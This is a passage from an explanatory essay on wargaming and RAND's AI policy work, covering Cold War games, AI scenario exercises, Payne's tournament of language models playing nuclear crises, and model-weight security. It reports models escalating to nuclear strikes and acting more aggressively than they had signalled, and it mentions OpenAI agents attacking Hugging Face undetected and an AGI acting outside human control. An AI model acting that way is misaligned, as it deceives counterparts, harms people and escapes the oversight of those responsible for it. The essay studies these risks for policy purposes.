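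### The Berlin games

Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department played the game from 8 to 11 September 1961. Another followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October, according to the Hoover Institution's archive entry *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961*. Nitze's list of proposed players included McGeorge Bundy, Dean Acheson, John McNaughton and Henry Kissinger. He gave the exercise the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because he thought a leak would be very damaging.

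Schelling, who ran the games, kept adding incidents that could have started a war, but the players kept finding ways to avoid one. Participants were struck by how hard it had been to start a fight. Two months earlier, Schelling had advised Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons as signals. The political scientist Reid Pauly later found a similar reluctance to use nuclear weapons in the records of American games played between 1958 and 1972.

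This caution is hard to interpret. Real officials might be even more careful, since they would be risking real lives. But players may also be cautious because they know that their colleagues are watching and that nobody will lose Berlin if they back down.

Games also provide little evidence about what happens after the first nuclear strike. According to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, many current simulations end as soon as nuclear hostilities begin, or have controllers who prevent escalation. Nitze had expected Schelling's signals to fail after the first strike.

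Nitze wanted the officials themselves to come to the September game because players would practice reading an enemy's intentions and conveying their own. In his proposal, he warned that such a game could neither predict outcomes nor test policies, because it contained too many arbitrary elements and a single experience could not prove much. Players had to agree not to take the course of events too seriously. The Hoover archive nevertheless describes the game as a test of how America should respond in Berlin.

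### The warning about Vietnam

In April and September 1964, the Joint Chiefs' war games staff ran two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, about gradually increasing military pressure on North Vietnam. The bombing failed in both. Hanoi's players sent more men into the South, and the American team had to choose between a wider war and retreat. By the end of Sigma II, the American team had committed large ground forces. Bundy and McNaughton took part in Sigma II, so at least two of the men who helped launch the real bombing six months later had seen bombing fail in a game.

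They could easily explain the result away. Americans had played the North Vietnamese, and American referees had decided how much damage the bombs did. The result also supported opposite conclusions. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force and another of the players, wanted much heavier bombing from the start and could blame the failure on the gradual approach, while someone who wanted to stay out of the war could blame bombing itself. Neither game offered a way to save South Vietnam, so an official who doubted that bombing would work might still prefer it to accepting defeat.

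Bayes' rule shows how much a failed game should have changed officials' minds. Suppose an official thinks bombing has a 50 percent chance of working. A game shows failure 80 percent of the time if bombing would fail, but also 50 percent of the time if it would work, because the players are guessing. After one failed game, the chance that bombing would work drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40), or about 38 percent. A second failure lowers it to about 28 percent if the two games are independent, but adds very little if the same staff made the same mistakes in both.

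The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes a game, Proud Prophet, that apparently had more influence. The 1983 game ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants, and it contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Many officials already doubted that idea, so the game may have strengthened an existing opinion, whereas Sigma was a warning against something officials were about to do. The Hoover Institution calls what happens among the players the "inner game", and the reasons for playing and the effects on policy the "outer game". The outer game is much harder to document.

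Researchers can get better evidence by playing more than one crisis. A RAND memorandum describes games about three crises in Europe, set between 1966 and 1969, in which players could escalate to limited or general war. If players behave the same way in all three, the details of one scenario probably don't explain their behavior, although the referees' influence may.

But even a single game can be good evidence about a plan. The American plan in the Sigma games included no response if Hanoi kept fighting. That gap existed whether or not the players correctly guessed what Hanoi would do. President Johnson could have asked his advisers to fill it before the bombing began.

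### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, puts players in charge of governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide what happens. In 2024 the organizers published lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between the players were destabilizing. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because players could steal each other's progress. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

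Forty-three games are far more than anyone played about Berlin, but these lessons come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison. The rules also assume that AI can become powerful enough to transform the world. If the rules reward whoever develops such AI first, players will keep racing, and running more games can't show whether real governments would get the same reward.

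*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, run during its preparation, in which players took the parts of governments, companies and AIs. The exercises helped the writers find reactions they might not have thought of alone. They are not independent evidence for the scenario, because the same people designed the games. A game that starts with an AI about to automate research can show what people might do next, but not whether such an AI will exist.

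RAND's Day After AGI exercises take their name from a format RAND used in the 1990s for nuclear proliferation and cyberwar. Players deal with a future crisis, then return to the present to decide what preparations would have helped. In a scenario called the Robot Insurgency, they act as the president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks. They don't know whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI that nobody controls is responsible. The right response depends heavily on which it is, since a threat of retaliation may deter a government but won't deter runaway software. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face for a week, which suggests that this part of the scenario is realistic.

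Like the Cold War games, these exercises are better for finding gaps than for measuring probabilities. To learn whether an inspection treaty prevents a race, for example, organizers would have to give the same crisis to many similar groups and include the treaty in only half of the games. That takes a lot of busy people's time, which is one reason to try language models as players.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

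In the 1980s, RAND built an automated wargame in which rule-based programs called "Sams" and "Ivans" made decisions for the two superpowers. Andrew Keith found, in a thesis cited by Air University, that the rules became so complex that officials could not interpret or control them, and the government abandoned the programs as decision-making tools. Language models explain their choices in plain English, which seems to solve this problem, although their stated reasons may not be what caused those choices.

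In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

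The models chose from 30 actions adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranks the steps between peace and all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see:

- 0: return all forces to their positions before the crisis
- 80: a full conventional assault
- 450: a nuclear strike on a military target
- 850: a threat to destroy major cities
- 1,000: a nuclear attack on the capital and population centers

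Eight options below 0 ran from a symbolic concession to complete surrender.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move, and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne could therefore compare the models' signals with their actions, both of which are central to Schelling's theory.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
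|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, and 850 in 16. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly.

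When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained in games without a deadline, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game. Gemini's opponents had difficulty judging which of its signals to believe.

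Payne sees support for Schelling because the models built reputations and exploited them. But coercion mostly failed. After a nuclear-level action (open nuclear signaling or anything higher), the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. When the action was at 450 or above, the figure was 18 percent by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another. Schelling had argued that coercion needs room for compromise, and these players left none because they never conceded anything.

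The game also contained a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Any action at or above nuclear signaling carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower action it had chosen.

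### What the rules rewarded

The results depend heavily on how Payne scored the games. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was wider. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians, and a model that destroyed its rival's cities could still win. In Schelling's theory, war is a disaster for both sides, but in Payne's game that was true mainly when both chose all-out war in the same turn.

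Under another rule, a threat against cities gained much less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Payne meant this to make threats depend on demonstrated willingness to use nuclear weapons, but it also gave the models a reason to use them early, so that later threats would have their full effect. The models could not see the numbers behind the rule, but they could see how territory had shifted after earlier turns.

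The wording of some scenarios very likely added to the escalation too. Players in one were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. Players in another were told that the side with more territory at the deadline would win everything.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, objects that Payne's totals for the models include 46 accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. This is a serious criticism of the figures for all-out war, but it matters less for the general pattern, because the models often deliberately chose very high steps on the escalation ladder.

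The 95 percent figure also needs care because it is the share of games, not choices, that included nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a response in each of 76 nuclear crises, with different countries and wordings. The model that chose nuclear use most often, a later version of Gemini, did so in 1.9 percent of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. The number of chances to escalate therefore explains much of the gap between 1.9 and 95 percent. The rest may come from the scoring, the pressure of a long contest or the particular models.

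Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence, that seven scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. He also says he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario that contained it. GPT-5.2 might have escalated because time was running out, or because the scenarios with deadlines also threatened it with destruction. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would help distinguish these explanations.

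### Evidence about models or about people

In their *War on the Rocks* reply, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models produce data about language models, not about people. A wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure. Players bring habits and professional experience that they may never mention in an interview, and the discussion afterwards helps reveal why they acted as they did. Without human players, the method no longer measures what its users want to know.

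Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published texts therefore gets a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie offer this only as a plausible explanation, and it doesn't account for GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training in which people rated the model's answers, but he can't prove it from outside OpenAI.

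Payne answers the main objection by arguing that games between models could still help us understand human crises if researchers first find out where models do and don't reason like people. The early comparisons are discouraging. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment with a US-China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The officials in Schelling's games were reluctant to start a fight, though their games had no score that rewarded starting one.

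A single model's answers also vary. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. According to their summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the model players at first avoided war over a border dispute, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. One tournament is therefore not enough to show how a model will behave under other rules.

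Data about models would still matter if governments relied on their advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader will hand over nuclear decisions to a machine or blindly follow its advice. That seems right, but a model could influence a decision without making it. If an officer asked for five options, the model might leave out every concession, and the president would then choose freely from an incomplete list.

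*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) considers a more extreme future in which governments let models conduct most of their strategy against other models. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in various scenarios and then discuss the lessons. He expects such models to trade dozens of moves a day, and thinks that even models aware of the danger could spiral toward conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few scenarios with a few models. His experiments can suggest what a larger study should test, but they can't show how often such spirals would occur.

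Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players. A model could draft background documents, suggest how an adversary might respond, and sort through hundreds of pages of notes after a game. This support might also make human games better evidence. If preparation took days instead of months, organizers could run the same crisis with twenty groups of officials and change one detail at a time, provided enough officials were available.

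## RAND's return to AI and the adviser's role

RAND began working on AI in the mid-1950s, about when the field got its name. Its researchers wanted to know how people and machines solve problems, and few of them asked what governments should do if the machines became powerful. RAND turned to that question in earnest only after 2022, with money from donors who were already worried about it.

### Newell, Simon and Dreyfus

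Allen Newell joined RAND in 1950 and helped build a mock air defense center, where Air Force crews practiced with simulated radar pictures. The machine that printed these pictures helped persuade Newell and Herbert Simon, a RAND consultant who studied decisions in organizations, that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. To prove B, the program looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Trying every proof would have taken far too long, so it used rules of thumb to choose what to try next. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

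In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. RAND then hired a skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as a consultant. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that the early programs were no more progress toward intelligence than climbing a tree is progress toward the Moon. AI researchers had stalled after some early successes, he said, because people don't think by following explicit rules. A good chess player, for example, notices what matters on the board without going through all the possibilities.

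He was right about the forecast, since no computer beat a world champion in a match until 1997. But he underestimated what machines could do by other means, and he lost a chess game to an MIT program in 1967. Modern AI systems learn from data instead of relying on rules written by programmers, so part of his objection no longer applies. Still, RAND had paid for and published an attack on its own researchers' work, over the objections of some of its computer scientists.

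### The return under Matheny

Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. He previously led White House policy on technology and national security, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). In December 2023 RAND launched a program, now called the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, on how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Its researchers publish papers and hold meetings, and they have run hundreds of games.

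Jim Mitre, who directs the division that houses the center, left Wall Street after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later helped set up the Pentagon's AI office. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he said that technologists who warn about AI are "a little out of their depth" on national security, and that many security officials don't know where the technology is going. RAND therefore brought the two groups together. Michael Mazarr said in RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026) that he was one of several security scholars who moved into AI work around the end of 2023.

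The center starts from the assumption that AI matching or exceeding people is technically credible, which Mitre and Predd state openly in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They don't claim to know when such AI will arrive, but they think a government that assumes it won't will have no ideas ready if it does. The assumption is reasonable for planning, since officials also prepare for wars they don't expect, but it leaves less room for a modern Dreyfus who would dispute it.

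### Five problems and two kinds of duty

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He then described five problems that AGI might cause:

- One country suddenly gets a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to respond in kind.
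- The balance of power shifts more slowly, as some countries adopt AGI better than others. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it.
- People without expertise learn to make dangerous weapons.
- An AGI acts on its own, outside human control.
- The race itself causes a war, because countries fear what a rival may be about to achieve.

Mitre warns against a strategy that solves one problem by making another worse. A crash program to build AGI might keep the United States ahead but push China into a race. A moratorium might prevent a loss of control but let another country get ahead.

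People who accept all five problems on the list can still disagree about a crash program, because the choice depends on how large they expect each loss to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected losses are 30 from a rival's wonder weapon, 10 from instability and 10 from loss of control. A crash program that changes them to 10, 25 and 20 raises the total from 50 to 55. If the first loss had been 40, the same program would have lowered the total from 60 to 55.

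In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that Washington has plans for AI technology but no full national strategy for a world changed by it. They compare six model strategies and look for "no-regret" steps, much as Hitch looked for military plans that would do well under many assumptions. They also think AI may take longer to change the balance of power than some enthusiasts claim.

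*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two goals meant to be acceptable to all sides, each depending on the other: a world in which people keep real control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rivals to build that world. Most people would agree with both. The hard disagreements are about means, since someone who wants to outrun China and someone who wants a treaty with China can both say they are pursuing stability.

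In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) asks what an American leader owes to foreigners. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but everyone has a reason to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that leaders should rule out strategies that risk an irreversible catastrophe before they weigh their own country's interests.

Suppose a policy would gain the United States 10 units of benefit but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do 500 units of harm to Americans and 10,000 to everyone else. A leader who counts only Americans would go ahead, because the expected harm of 5 is less than the gain, while a leader who counts everyone would refuse, because the expected harm is 105. Under Cibralic's rule, a leader would refuse even if the gain were 200. The rule is hard to apply because every AI policy, including doing nothing, carries some risk of catastrophe,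 so a leader has to decide how much risk is too much.

The Cold War strategists seldom put the question this way. When they wanted to spare Soviet cities, they argued mainly that the Soviets might then spare American ones.

RAND has also published Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of resilience and Root's games about sabotage.

### A disagreement about speed

RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers for a joint volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The volume's sharpest disagreement is between Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

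Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have progressed. She would shorten it by moving faster, provided governments and companies can see each other's test results and use of computing power. She also expects AGI to help, because a government could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to a blockade. If both governments' simulations produced similar results, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other.

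Brundage thinks the danger is that AI companies are moving too fast. The leading companies' own policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but now they often give outside testers only days or weeks to test them. He wants safety and security standards that can be checked worldwide.

Much of their disagreement comes from their forecasts. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage expects almost no such period, because he thinks computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. A state rushing to win has more reason to hide its progress, and she concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. An agreement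 between rivals to be open, if they could reach one, would help in a slow race too.

James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never test such a complicated strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon worries more about small groups that use AGI to make biological weapons or turn a society against itself. If he is right, the third problem on Mitre's list deserves more attention than the first. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders may act on their fear of a wonder weapon even if nobody can build one, which MAIM's proponents also argue. He suggests reassuring rivals as well as protecting projects and threatening retaliation.

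Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. But a state that wanted a secret weapon could leave the watermark off, and the leading companies could write the standards to keep smaller rivals out.

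### Protecting model weights

The closest modern counterpart to the bomber basing study is probably *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. Nevo's team studied how someone could steal a trained model, much as Wohlstetter's team had studied how an enemy could destroy bombers on the ground. They found 38 kinds of attack, from hacking and bribery to breaking into a building, and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and many disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority.

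A company has to defend against all these attacks because a thief needs only one to work. If a thief tries all 38 and each independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54 percent.

Others have adopted RAND's five security levels. Google DeepMind, for example, used them in its safety framework of February 2025 to specify how well it should protect models with dangerous abilities. But the highest level is hard to reach. In the volume with Perry World House, Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. The Air Force could follow RAND's advice by ordering its bombers home, but a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

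### The 2023 executive order

RAND's best-known influence on AI policy came through President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order's fourth section required developers of certain powerful models to report on their training and share the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. According to DailyAI's summary of that report, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a RAND spokesman replied that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

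Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it in September 2024. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for the fourth section. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in testimony to Congress six weeks before Biden signed it. RAND, however, described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

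The matching recommendations are weaker evidence of RAND's influence than Cruz suggested. Matheny and Alstott had both come to RAND from the White House, so they may have brought some of its ideas with them. In July 2023 the White House had already persuaded leading AI companies to promise safety tests and protection for model weights. Biden might well have signed a similar order without RAND, though supplying the text of a provision is more direct influence than most Cold War strategists had.

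In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the executive order, and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as noted in the statement *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. The government's AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up alongside the order, survived under a new name. A president could revoke the order's reporting rules with a signature, whereas the locks on nuclear weapons outlasted Kennedy partly because engineers had built them into the weapons.

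### Open Philanthropy's money

Much of the criticism of RAND's AI work concerns Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

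Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion, and said it had been impressed by his earlier work. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), another $10.5 million followed in October, the month of the executive order. Four later gifts of $2.5 million, $5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million brought the total to $32 million. The $6 million went to the RAND center that then housed the AGI program. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts, had written the harsh assessment of Herman Kahn's forecasts.

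Some RAND employees were uneasy. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had obtained a recording of a staff meeting about it. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its money beyond naming a subject. But the money was hard to turn down, and people who thought other AI problems more urgent became reluctant to say so publicly. He feared an "echo chamber" in which think tanks all said the same thing. Other critics thought the subject distracted from present harms such as racial bias. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that members of the House science committee worried that research from groups like RAND might influence the federal agency that sets technical standards for AI.

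RAND answers that donors have no influence over its findings, and that it reviews its research for quality and names its funders. The volume with Perry World House lists eight funders for the AGI program, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

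The answer responds well to the charge that donors buy conclusions, and nobody has shown that they did. The disagreement between Kreps and Brundage is also evidence against a party line. But a donor can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that of twenty honest researchers, ten think AGI is an urgent danger and ten don't. If a foundation pays eight of the first group and two of the second to write, all ten can say what they believe, and officials will still get the impression that four in five experts are alarmed. The only good remedy is to fund more people who disagree.

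Critics have also overreached. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. He also wrote that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. It was still fair to ask about his having been a member while running RAND.

The Examiner raised a similar complaint about Matheny's time in the White House. Matheny had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic later supported those limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, that he answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump's White House had used the same hiring law.

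The connection has since become a greater liability. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". An adviser funded by people the president has singled out as opponents may find it harder to get a hearing, even if the advice is good.

### Urgency and secrecy

An institution's culture, as well as money, can narrow an adviser's view. Daniel Ellsberg recalled that people at RAND in the late 1950s believed they were saving the world. In his first summer there, he worked seventy hours a week. The lights stayed on all night, and people talked only about work over lunch. He and Alain Enthoven, both in their twenties, didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to use it. At dinner parties, the wives left the table so the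 men could discuss secrets.

Haydn Belfield thought readers in the AI risk community would recognize this. He had heard people there make the same remarks about pensions and about being willing to work for free. He also saw the same long hours, blunt arguments and lack of diversity, and the same sense of knowing about a danger others had missed.

A sense of mission isn't evidence of error, since people who were about to prevent a disaster would probably feel the same way. The missile gap shows that the danger lies in assumptions everyone shares. RAND's analysts argued fiercely. When Ellsberg first ventured an opinion, Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted. But they were all working from the same secret estimates of Soviet missiles. Blunt argument is good at exposing a bad inference, but it won't correct a number that everyone accepts, and secrecy kept out people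 who might have questioned the estimates.

AI researchers have one advantage here, because most of their arguments are public and anyone can attack them. But they also share some assumptions, such as how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and people who doubt these assumptions are less likely to join the field.

### Air forces, foundations and companies

RAND has had all three kinds of sponsor. It began in 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, which sold planes to the service RAND was advising. This conflict of interest was one reason RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The Ford Foundation helped finance the new organization, while the Air Force remained its main client and let it choose many of its own projects.

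| Sponsor | What the adviser gains | What the sponsor can withhold | Advice that is hardest to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | Secret intelligence, and a client that can act | Contracts and clearances | Buy fewer bombers |
| Foundation | Freedom to choose projects and publish | The next grant | The foundation's main worry is misplaced |
| AI company | A view of unreleased models | Access | Delay the product |

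The Air Force could act on RAND's advice itself, but a foundation has no such power, so an adviser funded by grants has to persuade someone else, usually a president, Congress or a company. This makes the adviser freer but also more like a lobbyist, which helps explain why RAND's work on the executive order provoked much more suspicion than its work on bomber bases.

Access to facts has changed too. In the 1950s, governments held the most important secrets, and RAND's analysts could read many of them, although Strategic Air Command withheld much of its war plan. Companies now hold many of the most important facts about AI. Analysts with a security clearance may know what American spies have learned about Chinese laboratories but not what a laboratory in San Francisco is testing. METR's team at Anthropic can see more, but only as long as Anthropic allows it.

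RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on 26 games about economic crises caused by AGI, recommends that the government learn to evaluate advanced AI itself instead of relying on what companies report. RAND funded the work itself. Government evaluators would answer to elected officials and, if they had legal powers, would not depend on a company's goodwill. They could also come under political pressure, as intelligence analysts did over the missile gap, so outside evaluators would still be useful as a check.

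### Are outside strategists worth having?

Officials have little time to think about events that may be ten years away, and the people who know most about a weapon or a model often have a stake in it. In 1961, for example, a Navy officer who criticized the war plan was also defending the Navy's submarines. An outsider can ask a question that no department wants to raise and keep working on it when the government changes. RAND also has credibility with people who distrust the AI industry. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a journalist put off by the movement's "techno-babble" read a RAND report on a friend's advice. Many of its assumptions made no sense to him, but he thought its recommendations were sensible, particularly that public institutions should have a say in how AI develops.

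The case against advisers is that they are unelected and rarely bear the consequences of their mistakes. They can present a value judgment as a technical finding. A damage goal of 90 percent, for example, can look like an engineering requirement. They can also make a danger worse by describing it. If RAND tells officials that AGI may produce a wonder weapon, some will conclude that the United States must get it first, whatever RAND recommends. Mitre saw this risk in calls for a new Manhattan Project, and listing instability as a separate problem partly addresses it.

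The case for outside strategists is stronger when their work is specific enough to check. An engineer can test whether a company's defenses would stop one of the 38 kinds of attack. There is no similar test for a national strategy, so officials need to hear from advisers with different sponsors and starting assumptions. RAND could provide some of that variety itself by again commissioning someone who thinks the whole program rests on a mistake, as it did with Dreyfus.
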